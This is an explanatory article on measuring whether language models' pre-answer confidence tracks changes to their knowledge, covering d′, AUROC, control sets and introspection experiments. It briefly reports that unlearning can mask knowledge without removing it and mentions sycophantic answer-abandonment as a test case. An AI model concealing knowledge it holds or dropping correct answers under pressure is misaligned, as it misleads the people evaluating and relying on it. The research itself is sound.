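# Testing whether a language model's self-predicted correctness tracks changes in what it knows

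## What is predicted, what is changed, and how tracking is measured

Self-predicted correctness is a language model's estimate, made before it answers a question, of how likely its answer is to be right. Software built on language models can use these estimates to decide whether to answer, look something up first, or pass the question to a stronger model. The estimates can be fairly accurate on ordinary test questions while depending little on what the model knows, because hard questions often look hard. Some researchers therefore change what the model knows and check whether its estimates change to match.

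*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) quotes the question "Which city does David Soul come from?" from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with short answers. Suppose a small model answers "Los Angeles". In a new conversation that doesn't include that answer, a researcher asks the model whether it would get the question right, and it replies "no". The researcher then trains the model on the correct answer, Chicago, and repeats both requests in separate conversations. The model now answers "Chicago". If it still predicts that it would get the question wrong, the self-prediction has missed the change. If it predicts that it would get the question right, the self-prediction may have followed the new knowledge, or the training may have made the model more likely to say yes to any question. Researchers can't tell these two cases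 apart with one question, so they need sets of questions, including some that the model isn't trained on.

### Correctness and self-prediction

Correctness, Y(q), is 1 if the model's answer to question q is right and 0 if it is wrong. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) generate the answer by always picking the model's most likely next token. Another model then checks the answer against the reference answer, so that harmless differences in spelling or form don't count as errors.

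Self-predicted correctness, J(q), comes from a yes-or-no prompt. The researcher reads off the probabilities the model assigns to the two replies and computes

J(q) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If "yes" has probability 0.30 and "no" has 0.50, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other words, J is 0.30/0.80, or 0.375. Both teams use this score, but Fu and colleagues ask "Can you answer this question correctly?", while Park and colleagues tell the model to return "Yes" only if it knows the answer and is sure of it. Requiring certainty will probably lower J across questions, so a before-and-after comparison has to use the same prompt both times.

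The two requests go into separate contexts because a model that can see its own answer can grade it, which is easier than predicting whether it will be correct. Fu and colleagues measured this difference on 440 mathematics problems, using a model they had trained to judge itself. The model's mean J was 0.05 higher for problems it solved than for problems it failed when it saw only the question, and 0.32 higher when it could see its full worked solution.

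### Scoring the match

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly, and a J above 0.5 counts as a prediction of "can answer". The prediction is "can answer" for 48 of the 60 questions answered correctly and 16 of the 40 answered incorrectly. The false "can answer" rate is the share of incorrectly answered questions that were predicted "can answer", which is 16/40, or 0.40. The false "cannot answer" rate is the share of correctly answered questions that were predicted "cannot answer", which is 12/60, or 0.20.

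Plain agreement, the share of questions on which the self-prediction matched the result (here 48 + 24 = 72 questions, or 72%), can be high even if a model's self-predictions don't distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. A model that gets 90% of questions right can reach 90% agreement by answering "yes" every time. In tests by Park and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, since superseded, answered 92.68% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and its self-reports agreed with its results 90.71% of the time, the highest agreement of the three commercial models tested. With the same answers, predicting "yes" every time would have given 92.68% agreement. The published figures imply that Gemini said yes to about 88% of the questions it got wrong.

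Park and colleagues prefer a statistic from psychology called type 2 d′ ("type 2" because it concerns judgments about one's own answers):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that got a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the same as the false "can answer" rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. For the model with 48 hits out of 60 and 16 false alarms out of 40, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. A model that says yes 95% of the time whether it is right or wrong has a d′ of exactly 0. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95, with almost the same accuracy and nearly nine points less agreement.

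d′ has its own weakness. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that the formula assumes two normal curves of equal width, one for confidence on right answers and one for confidence on wrong answers. That assumption is false for judgments about one's own performance, and a general leaning towards "yes" can leak back into the score. d′ also has no value at all when either rate is exactly 0 or 1.

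AUROC avoids both problems. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correctly answered question has a higher J than a randomly chosen wrongly answered one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model has J values of 0.9 and 0.4 on two questions it gets right, and 0.6 and 0.2 on two it gets wrong. The right answer has the higher J in three of the four right–wrong pairs (0.4 against 0.6 is the exception), so AUROC is 0.75. A cut-off of 0.5 discards the order of values on the same side of it. With that cut-off, the hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 0.5, so d′ is 0. A model with the same J for every question has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance.

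AUROC ignores the level of J. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the extreme case of someone who reports 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. This person's confidence orders the answers perfectly but is far too high on the wrong ones.

### Changing the model, then testing it again

An intervention is any deliberate change to the model that alters which questions it answers correctly, or what it answers. Knowledge fine-tuning trains the model further on questions and their answers. These may concern real facts or, as in the dataset built for *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025), events that never happened. Judgment fine-tuning trains the model on whether its own answers are correct. Model editing changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about a particular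 fact. One widely used editing method, MEMIT, spreads related changes over several layers of the network, according to the survey in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on another model's responses, as in *Looking Inward* (2024). This changes what the model answers but may not make it correct more often.

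None of these interventions reliably does only what the researcher intended, so researchers have to measure Y again after each one, both on the altered questions and on any questions they plan to compare them with. Fu and colleagues applied ordinary knowledge fine-tuning to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, using 5,000 TriviaQA questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.680 to 0.874, so the model still got about 13% of them wrong. On 1,000 held-out questions, accuracy fell from 0.672 to 0.546. Anyone who kept the old labels for the held-out questions would have counted many new errors as correct answers, and a J that had not changed would have looked better than it was.

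Their MEMIT test shows the same hazard in the opposite direction. After they edited 200 facts, the model's accuracy on them rose from 0.035 to 0.640, so it still got 72 wrong. If we assume every edit worked, we would count a correct "no" on those 72 as a failure of self-prediction.

Training on self-assessment also changes accuracy. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned models on judgment, the smallest model's accuracy fell 14 percentage points from 20%, while the larger models' accuracy changed by three points at most. Park and colleagues rewarded models for both correct answers and accurate self-reports, and one three-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 35.67% to 51.20%. When they instead applied reinforcement learning to a model that had just learned invented facts, its accuracy on those facts dropped to nearly zero, leaving no new knowledge for it to assess.

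The order of editing and training also matters. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that later training usually weakens earlier edits. In one case, however, fine-tuning the older model GPT2-XL on unrelated data after a thousand MEMIT edits raised the edits' success rate by 3.37 points, as some edits that had failed began to work.

After unlearning, Y = 0 may not mean that the knowledge is gone. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports that training a model to reply "I don't know" about a topic can mask the knowledge without removing it. Y is then 0 because the model does not give the answer, and a "yes" to the self-prediction prompt counts as a false "can answer" even though the model still has the knowledge. Edited facts have a milder version of the problem, since an edit that works on the exact prompt may fail on a natural rewording. The practical remedy is to use one fixed wording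 of the question for both Y and J and test paraphrases separately.

### Altered questions against matched controls

With Y measured afresh, tracking means that J moves, question by question, with the correctness that the intervention has changed. The central measure starts from two sets. The altered questions are those the intervention targets. The matched control questions are like them in topic, form and difficulty, but the intervention leaves them alone. Then

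D(J) = (change in mean J on altered questions) − (change in mean J on control questions),

and D(Y) is the same calculation with accuracy in place of J. Economists call this difference in differences. The control set supplies an estimate of how far J would have drifted on the altered questions if the model had gone through the training without learning those particular answers.

In this hypothetical example, a model initially answers 50 questions correctly in each of two matched sets of 100. A researcher teaches it the 50 answers it lacks in one set and none in the other, and a new test confirms that it learned all 50. The table shows three models in this situation, each with a mean J of 0.50 at the start.

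| | Taught set, before → after | Control set, before → after | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Mean J, model that tracks | 0.50 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Mean J, model that judges by wording alone | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 |
| Mean J, model that grows more confident everywhere | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0 |

The model that judges by wording gets 0 because the wording of the questions did not change. Even if training changed which wordings it treats as easy, its predictions would rise or fall about equally on both sets, since the sets match. The controls are needed to detect the model that grows more confident everywhere, because its gain of 0.30 on the taught questions alone looks like partial tracking.

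D(Y) should be reported with D(J) because the target for D(J) is rarely exactly +0.50. If the training also lowered accuracy on the control set to 0.40, D(Y) would be +0.60. A model that tracked perfectly would then also have a D(J) of +0.60, partly because its J would be lower on the control questions it had forgotten.

The safest way to choose control questions is to start with one pool of questions, pick at random which to teach, and keep the rest as controls. Park and colleagues taught a model half of the FictionalQA question-answer pairs, which leaves the other half available for comparison. The control questions must also be independent of the taught facts. For example, changing a model's answer about where someone was born may also change its answer about their country of birth, so the country question would not be a suitable control. Researchers who study model editing test for this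 kind of spillover.

Many papers report only AUROC before and after, but a change in AUROC cannot measure tracking. In the worked example, AUROC can't be calculated for the taught set because no wrong answers remain to compare with the right ones. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of people using AI assistants, excludes participants with all-right or all-wrong answers for the same reason. If the two sets are pooled, a model whose J is always 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong has an AUROC of 1.0 both before and after the lesson, even though it tracked all 50 changes.

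The opposite error, in which AUROC rises although J has not changed, is worse. For example, a model might give a J of 0.8 to each of 50 easy-looking questions and 0.2 to each of 50 hard-looking ones. If it answers 25 of each kind correctly, AUROC is 0.5. If it is then taught the answers to the other 25 easy-looking questions, its 25 remaining errors are all on hard-looking questions, and AUROC rises to 0.83. J is the same as before on every question, and AUROC rises only because what the model knows now happens to fit J better.

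That case is contrived, but the general point is an old one in psychology. Fleming and Lau note that AUROC changes when task performance changes, even if the ability to judge one's own answers stays the same, and Servajean and Servajean give the same warning to researchers who compare language models. The warning applies directly to interventions that change accuracy. Psychologists have a corrected measure, meta-d′, which is how well an ideal judge would have to perform the task to produce the observed confidence ratings. But it requires tasks with two possible answers, and Park and colleagues decided against it because trivia questions are open-ended.

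The size of D(J) depends on how much of the scale the model uses. A model that rates right answers at 100% and wrong ones at 99% could track every change in the worked example and still show a D(J) of only +0.005. D(J) is also an average, so a model that raised J on the whole taught topic could match it without telling one question from another. Where the model fails to learn some of the facts, as with the 72 unsuccessful MEMIT edits, a finer check is to compare the change in J on the facts it learned with the change on the facts it didn't. Training also exposes the model to the taught questions as well as their answers, so J might rise because the text has become familiar. The control set cannot solve this problem, but the same comparison helps with it.

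The expected results of these comparisons depend on how the model produces J. If it works out what it would answer and judges from that, J should move when the answer does. If it estimates difficulty from surface features of the question, such as topic, length, phrasing and the fame of the person named, teaching it the answer should not change J beyond any change seen on the controls. If it relies on cues that usually accompany correct answers, such as familiarity and answer consistency (how strongly its answers to a question concentrate on a single one), J can rise after training whether the learned answer is right or wrong.

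## The view that a model consults its own answer

On this view, a model asked whether it could name David Soul's home city first works out internally that it would answer "Chicago", then bases its yes or no on that answer. The best evidence that models can do anything like this comes from experiments on properties of an answer that are simpler than its truth, such as its second letter.

In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues call the ability introspection. By their definition, a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" doesn't qualify, because many models could work it out. "I am GPT-4o" probably doesn't either, since the developer is likely to have put it in the training data. "I am bad at three-digit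 multiplication" could be introspective if the training data contained no corrections of the model's sums, but if it contained many, the stronger model could draw the same conclusion from them.

Binder and colleagues propose self-simulation as the mechanism. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the second character of the response it would give to "Near the summits of Mount". The model would first compute the word it would produce, "Fuji", and then pick out the "u" in later layers. Both steps would happen before the model writes anything, and the experiments did not let models reason in writing first. For correctness, the researchers suggest that the model forms a distribution over possible answers and reports the probability of its own answer as its confidence, so a probability of 80% becomes a report of 80% confidence. They tested whether models have this kind of access to themselves,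 and left the mechanism as a hypothesis.

### Self-prediction against an outside model

If asked for the response itself, a model could ignore the word "suppose" and simply answer, so the researchers asked about properties of the response instead. These included a particular character or word, whether a number was even, whether a multiple-choice answer was one of two named options, and whether a choice favoured wealth. To get the correct reply, they asked the same model the question alone in a separate conversation at temperature 0, where a model gives its most likely output.

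They trained each model on about 30,000 of these questions and replies, drawn from six datasets, and tested it on six others. The properties were the same in training and testing, so a model might be trained to predict the second character of its reply on Wikipedia sentences and then be tested on the same property with lists of animals. Training raised the average accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, from 32.6% to 49.4% on the held-out datasets. Before training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply to that type of question. The rise probably overstates what GPT-4o learned about itself. Untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and refusals counted as wrong predictions, so some of the improvement may come from learning to reply at all.

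Comparing a model with a trained outsider avoids that problem. The researchers trained GPT-4o to predict the behaviour of Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, using the same examples that Llama had received about itself. Llama's predictions of its own behaviour were correct 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o's predictions of Llama, even though GPT-4o was the stronger model in general. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, general ability can't explain the advantage. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

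More examples probably would not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. Llama probably had not memorised facts about itself beforehand either, since models predicted themselves poorly before this training. Only GPT-4o beat the baseline of always guessing the most common reply, and only slightly. A simple habit, such as always repeating the last item of a list, does not explain the gap, because the outsider could have learned it too.

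The most suggestive result concerns replies left out of the training examples, which contained only the single most likely reply. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it predicted its own tendencies accurately, it would give "a" as the second character 70% of the time and "e" 30%. For second characters on the animal lists, self-prediction training cut the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7, while training as an outsider cut it only to 21.3. One would expect this difference if the model computes a whole distribution of answers and reads the property from it. However, Llama showed no clear advantage of this kind when predicting whether its answer would be one of two given multiple-choice options, the property closest to answering a factual question.

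### Changing the behaviour being predicted

To test whether self-predictions follow a change in behaviour, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had already trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it further on 1,000 responses from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to ordinary prompts. None of these examples asked for a self-prediction. The researchers used another model's responses rather than random ones so that the new behaviour would be sensible and about as complex as the old.

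The researchers then used prompts that were not among the 1,000. In their illustration, the old model continues the list "France, Japan, Portugal" with Somalia and the changed model continues it with China, so the second character changes from "o" to "h". In a separate conversation, they asked the changed model what the second character of its response would be. They counted "h" as matching the model's new behaviour and "o" as matching its old behaviour.

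The comparison included only held-out prompts on which the behaviour had changed, because on any other prompt an outdated prediction would look the same as an up-to-date one. The changed model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones.

The model's predictions matched its new behaviour clearly more often than its old behaviour, which is the main baseline here, but they were still wrong about the new behaviour almost two-thirds of the time. If the property being predicted changed on every scored prompt, about 43% of the predictions matched neither behaviour. However, these prompts were probably harder to predict than average. If training on a thousand examples from other prompts was enough to change a response, the model likely had several candidate responses with nearly equal probability.

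Fine-tuning can also narrow a model's range of responses, which makes its behaviour easier to guess. To check for this, the researchers resampled the test prompts so that always guessing the most common reply would score equally well against the old and the new behaviour. The predictions still fitted the new behaviour better. The researchers did not have an outside model predict the changed GPT-4o, arguing instead that another model trained on the same data would be unlikely to change in the same way on unseen prompts.

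Models' ability to predict themselves was also fragile. They began to lose it when the researchers used more than 1,000 Claude responses. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce the loss, but the researchers left these out to keep the experiment simple. Similarly, if J does not change after someone teaches a model new facts, the model may never have consulted its answer, or the teaching may have damaged its ability to do so.

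### Training that moves its own target

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, repeated the self-prediction training on four newer open models, again with 30,000 examples. Accuracy on held-out categories rose from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 34.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3-30B. A Gemma and a DeepSeek model improved less. Always guessing the most common reply would have been right between 38% and 43% of the time. Models can clearly learn the task, but these figures compare each model with itself before this training, not with an outside predictor.

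Self-prediction training can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to predict. In a related experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models to state how often they would answer "yes" to groups of questions, using labels from the models' behaviour before this training. They measured each model's bias towards "yes", meaning how much more often it endorses a behaviour when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured bias on held-out categories.

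| Model | Before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

After training, Llama's predictions were closer to its new behaviour than to the behaviour in its training labels. The predictions could have tracked the change in behaviour, but training could equally have pulled the behaviour towards the predictions, since the same weights produce both. Qwen's predictions fitted its behaviour before training. Researchers therefore have to measure behaviour again after training.

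Blandfort and Pawar also checked how well the average behaviour of other models predicted each trained model's behaviour. On DiscrimEval, a test of demographic bias in decisions, training Llama on its "yes" rates raised the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour by 0.22. The average of the other models, which uses no information from Llama, improved as a predictor by 0.13. So more than half of Llama's gain may have come from behaving more like the other models. When they trained Llama in the style of *Looking Inward*, essentially none of its gain on DiscrimEval was specific to Llama.

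In the original experiments, the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o is fairly safe from this problem. The researchers trained GPT-4o on Llama's behaviour after Llama's self-prediction training, so both models were predicting the same changed behaviour. The rise from 32.6% to 49.4% lacks this control, so the problem could still affect it.

In the behaviour-change experiment, training on Claude's responses may have made GPT-4o behave more like a typical AI assistant. GPT-4o's predictions would then match its new behaviour better than its old behaviour even if it only predicted what assistants usually say, without consulting its own answer. Equalising the most common reply doesn't rule this out, because the typical response can differ from prompt to prompt. Asking another model to predict the changed GPT-4o's behaviour on the same prompts would have tested this possibility directly.

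Models seem to rely on a general picture of assistants when they describe their broader tendencies. Across nine evaluations and twelve models, Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of only 0.04 between how models said they would behave in a described situation and how they behaved. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but it was 0.28 when the model saw the same questions and was asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of itself. Self-prediction training barely improved these broader descriptions. Llama's average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.19, while its accuracy on single prompts rose by almost 28 points.

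They tentatively suggest that the next response to a prompt is already present in the network's activations as the model processes that prompt, so training only has to connect the prediction to that information, whereas a rate over many situations isn't present in any single pass. J(q) concerns one question at a time, like the predictions that models learn easily, so failures to predict broad tendencies are weaker evidence against it.

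### Privileged access and similar models

Another objection is that Llama may be better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behavior simply because the two models are so different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared models with very similar ones, including versions of one model that differ only in their random starting point. They used 21 open models and did not train them to predict themselves. For pairs of sentences, one of them ungrammatical, they measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability and separately asked it which was better English.

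If a model consults itself, its judgments should fit its own probabilities better than they fit the probabilities of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage once they controlled for how similar the models were. Even within a single model, the correlation between judgments and probabilities never exceeded 0.25 on the pairs where models disagreed. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result.

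This fits the poor performance of untrained models in *Looking Inward*. Together, the results suggest that models don't reliably consult themselves in this way unless trained to, although Song and colleagues allow that larger, closed models might do better. The objection is weaker here as an argument against the trained models. If Llama predicts its answer by running the question through its own weights, a near-twin with nearly identical weights could do the same and get nearly the same result. Llama's knowledge would then not be private, but Llama would still be consulting its own answer. The objection does weaken the inference from a self-prediction advantage to self-simulation, since a model's guess about what any assistant would say may reflect its own tendencies.

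In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue for a stricter definition of introspection. They accept that self-simulation would give a model privileged access, but they also require the model to represent its own states as states, for example by registering that it guessed an answer. They point out that classifying the sentiment of a review also depends on a model's internal states, and nobody calls that introspection. A model could predict its own correctness without meeting this further requirement. If it turned the probability of its answer into a "yes" or "no", its J would depend on its answer, whether or not it represented the answer as its own.

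*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) also requires the model's report to be more reliable than anything an outsider could learn with the same computation or less. Predicting the second character of its own response has difficulty meeting this condition, because anyone who can run Llama can give it the original prompt and read the character. The paper nonetheless cites *Looking Inward* as evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models. Self-predicted correctness is a more promising test, since running the model reveals its answer but not whether the answer is true.

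Newer models show a small advantage even without self-prediction training. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain their decisions. Other models then used each explanation to predict the first model's decisions on similar cases. The model's own explanations removed a larger share of the prediction errors than explanations from outside models that had reached the same decision, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points in all five model families. Some of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, although the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, also had an advantage. The models had often already given their decision when they explained it, so the result is only indirect evidence about predictions made before answering.

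None of these behavioural tests shows self-simulation happening inside a network. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) comes closer. Its models learned a simple set of preferences from decisions alone, and some then reported those preferences faithfully without any training in self-report. In the faithful models, the preferences were represented in the same place as the mechanism that appears to produce self-reports. The experiment covered one model family, and its method can distinguish groups of models but not individual ones. But self-simulation requires a shared internal cause, and accuracy scores can't establish one.

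### From the answer to its truth

Binder and colleagues also report cases where self-prediction failed, some of which we would expect if models rely on self-simulation. Models did no better than always guessing the most common reply when asked to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of a response, or whether a film review would be positive. These properties depend on many words, and a model probably can't simulate all of them before it starts writing.

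Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would abandon its answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", a test of sycophancy. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, both well above the 50% baseline. A model can therefore predict its own behavior fairly well on a task where access to itself gives it no advantage.

The skill also transferred poorly. On a broad test of models' knowledge of themselves and their situation, self-prediction training raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.47 to 0.48. The score rose clearly on just one task, from 0.26 to 0.41. That task was to predict the model's own next words, which is close to what it had been trained to do.

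In early experiments, most models also failed to beat the baseline when predicting whether their answer to a question would be correct. Binder and colleagues suspect that the properties models failed to predict generally required simulating too many words. That can't fully explain the failure on correctness, because their example is a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. The baseline may have been hard to beat, as it was for Gemini 3 Flash on TriviaQA. But correctness also differs in kind from the properties that models learned to predict.

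The correctness of an answer depends on the facts as well as the answer, whereas its second character depends only on the answer. If A(q) is the model's answer to question q and T(q) is the true answer, then Y(q) is 1 only when A(q) matches T(q). Perfect self-simulation would supply A(q) but not T(q). In the David Soul example, the model could perfectly simulate its answer both before training ("Los Angeles") and after training ("Chicago"). Unless something else distinguishes the two answers, there is no reason to expect J to differ between them.

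The view therefore needs a second step, in which the model assesses the answer it has simulated. It may use the answer's probability, as Binder and colleagues propose. J would then rise when training replaces a low-probability wrong answer with a high-probability right one. It would also rise if training made a wrong answer highly probable, and it would hardly change if the old wrong answer was already as probable as the new answer. This version overlaps with the view that models rely on answer consistency, because a model gives high-probability answers consistently.

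The other possibility is that the model simulates its answer and grades it as it would grade a written one. In Fu and colleagues' mathematics test, the trained model separated solved problems from failed ones far better when it could see its full solution. This suggests that models simulate their answers incompletely at best, since a complete simulation would have made the visible solution nearly redundant. But mathematical solutions are long, and a one-word trivia answer would be much easier to simulate.

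The behaviour-change experiment tested only whether a model can keep track of changes in what it would say. Claude's responses changed GPT-4o's answers, but nobody measured whether those answers became more accurate or whether GPT-4o's confidence in them changed. Binder and colleagues extend the case to correctness by citing evidence that self-assessment carries over to unfamiliar questions, and mixed but generally positive results from comparisons of how well models and outsiders predict the models' correctness. A model has little room for an advantage in such comparisons when other models find the same things hard. In Blandfort and Pawar's capability evaluation, which covers the subjects of a standard multiple-choice exam, only about 4% of the reliable variation in a model's results across subjects was specific to that model.

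## The view that the question's wording is enough

If questions that are hard for one model are mostly hard for others, a model could predict its own correctness fairly well without using any information about itself. For example, it might predict whether it can name David Soul's home city using only the facts that the question is about a biographical detail of a moderately famous actor and that language models often get such details wrong. An accurate J would then not be evidence of self-knowledge, because any other reader of the question could predict the model's correctness equally well.

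### Difficulty that models share

Models often fail on the same questions, and even give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree substantially when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. In one set of test results, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

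Signals taken from a single model can also reflect difficulty that other models share. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave a model seven rewordings of each competition mathematics problem and measured how often its answers disagreed. The rate of disagreement had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.56 with the share of other models that failed the original problem. Among problems that the first model had solved, the correlation was still 0.42 on one problem set and 0.55 on the other. So even when a model solves a problem, other models are more likely to fail it if the first model's answers vary across rewordings. This signal comes from repeated answering, so it isn't a form of J, but a J based on the same uncertainty would also predict other models' failures.

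Much of a problem's difficulty is visible in its wording. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a simple predictor on the words in each problem, with rarer words weighted more heavily. Its predictions of how hard school students found competition problems correlated with the students' results at 0.72 to 0.74. Predicting how often a particular language model would succeed was harder, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.47. Predictors trained on the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing the problem, reached 0.40 to 0.64.

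The hidden states therefore contained information that the word counts missed, though a better text-based predictor might have found some of it in the problem's wording too. Even crude text features sometimes predicted success better than hidden states did. For one small model solving mathematics problems, problem length predicted success with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for a simple predictor using the model's hidden states.

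### What topic and fame can predict

Suppose a model answers 400 questions. It knows more about geography than history, and more about famous names than obscure ones. A predictor groups the questions by topic and fame, and gives every question in a group the same J, equal to the model's success rate for that group.

| Group | Right | Wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography, famous name | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
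| Geography, obscure name | 60 | 40 | 0.6 |
| History, famous name | 40 | 60 | 0.4 |
| History, obscure name | 10 | 90 | 0.1 |

Pairing each of the 200 right answers with each of the 200 wrong ones gives 40,000 pairs. The right answer has the higher J in 33,000 of them, counting each tie as half, so AUROC is 0.825. The predictor is also perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the questions with a J of 0.6 get right answers. But within any one group its AUROC is 0.5, because it has no information about any particular fact.

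Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe how such a predictor fails when a model knows little history but happens to know about Abraham Lincoln. A person in that position would recognise that they knew about Lincoln, while a predictor that had learned to expect wrong answers to history questions would predict that the model would answer incorrectly.

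They found several of these shortcuts in datasets that researchers use to test whether models know what they know. In Mintaka, a collection of trivia questions, Llama-3-8B answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of questions with numerical answers. ParaRel lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field of work. The answer "mathematics" is marked wrong, although Bernoulli worked in both, so a predictor can learn that answers to questions about fields of work are often marked wrong. SelfAware tests whether models can identify unanswerable questions, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The correct label is the same for every model, so a high score requires only reading comprehension.

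To estimate the combined effect of such shortcuts, Seo and colleagues trained two predictors of whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The first used Llama's hidden states. The second used a numerical summary of the question from sBERT, a language model about 350 times smaller, which can capture a question's topic and type but probably encodes few of the answers. They took the second predictor's AUROC as the part of the first's score that the question alone could explain, and attributed the rest to Llama's information about itself.

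On ParaRel, the predictor that used only sBERT embeddings of the question reached an AUROC of 0.826, almost the same as in the invented example. The predictor that used Llama's hidden states reached 0.888, so only the difference of 0.06 could be attributed to self-knowledge. On the five other datasets, the question-only predictor scored between 0.667 and 0.701.

The researchers then removed some of the shortcuts. When they trained and tested on different ParaRel topics, the AUROC from the question alone fell to 0.576 and the AUROC from Llama's hidden states fell to 0.703. Most of the original score had depended on topics the predictor had already seen. But the gap between the two predictors' scores doubled to 0.13, so Llama's hidden states contained information that sBERT's summary lacked. The researchers found the same pattern in HotpotQA, another trivia dataset, when they removed two-choice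 questions. The hidden-state predictor's AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.732, while its lead over the question-only predictor grew from 0.12 to 0.18.

The subtraction cannot show how much a predictor relies on wording. Suppose a model used only self-knowledge to predict exactly which ParaRel questions it would get right. Its AUROC would be 1.0, but the method would attribute only 0.174 of that to self-knowledge, because a question's topic also happens to predict much of the model's correctness. The remainder can also overstate self-knowledge, since it includes the effect of any feature of the question that sBERT is too small to detect.

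A stronger reader of the question can remove the remaining advantage of hidden states, at least on familiar material. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on TriviaQA. A predictor using question summaries from a large OpenAI model slightly outperformed a simple predictor using each model's own hidden states. When they applied the same predictors to new questions about cities and birth years, the hidden-state predictor was ahead by 5 to 22 AUROC points. The two predictors had therefore learned different things, despite their similar scores on TriviaQA.

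### Two models predicting each other

In *Looking Inward*, Llama was much better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's own behaviour. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the corresponding cross-prediction test for correctness, using Qwen2.5-72B from Alibaba and Llama3-70B from Meta. The two models have the same number of layers and hidden size, so the same fine-tuning procedure should suit both about equally well.

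The researchers collected both models' written responses to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and had another model mark them against the correct answers. They then trained each model to predict its own marks and, separately, the other model's. Each training run used about 10,000 examples, with about 3,500 others for testing. In one version the predictor saw the question and the full response, and in the other it saw only the question and the name of the model that would answer.

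| Model predicted | Predictor | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, response shown | AUROC, response shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Llama | Qwen | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |

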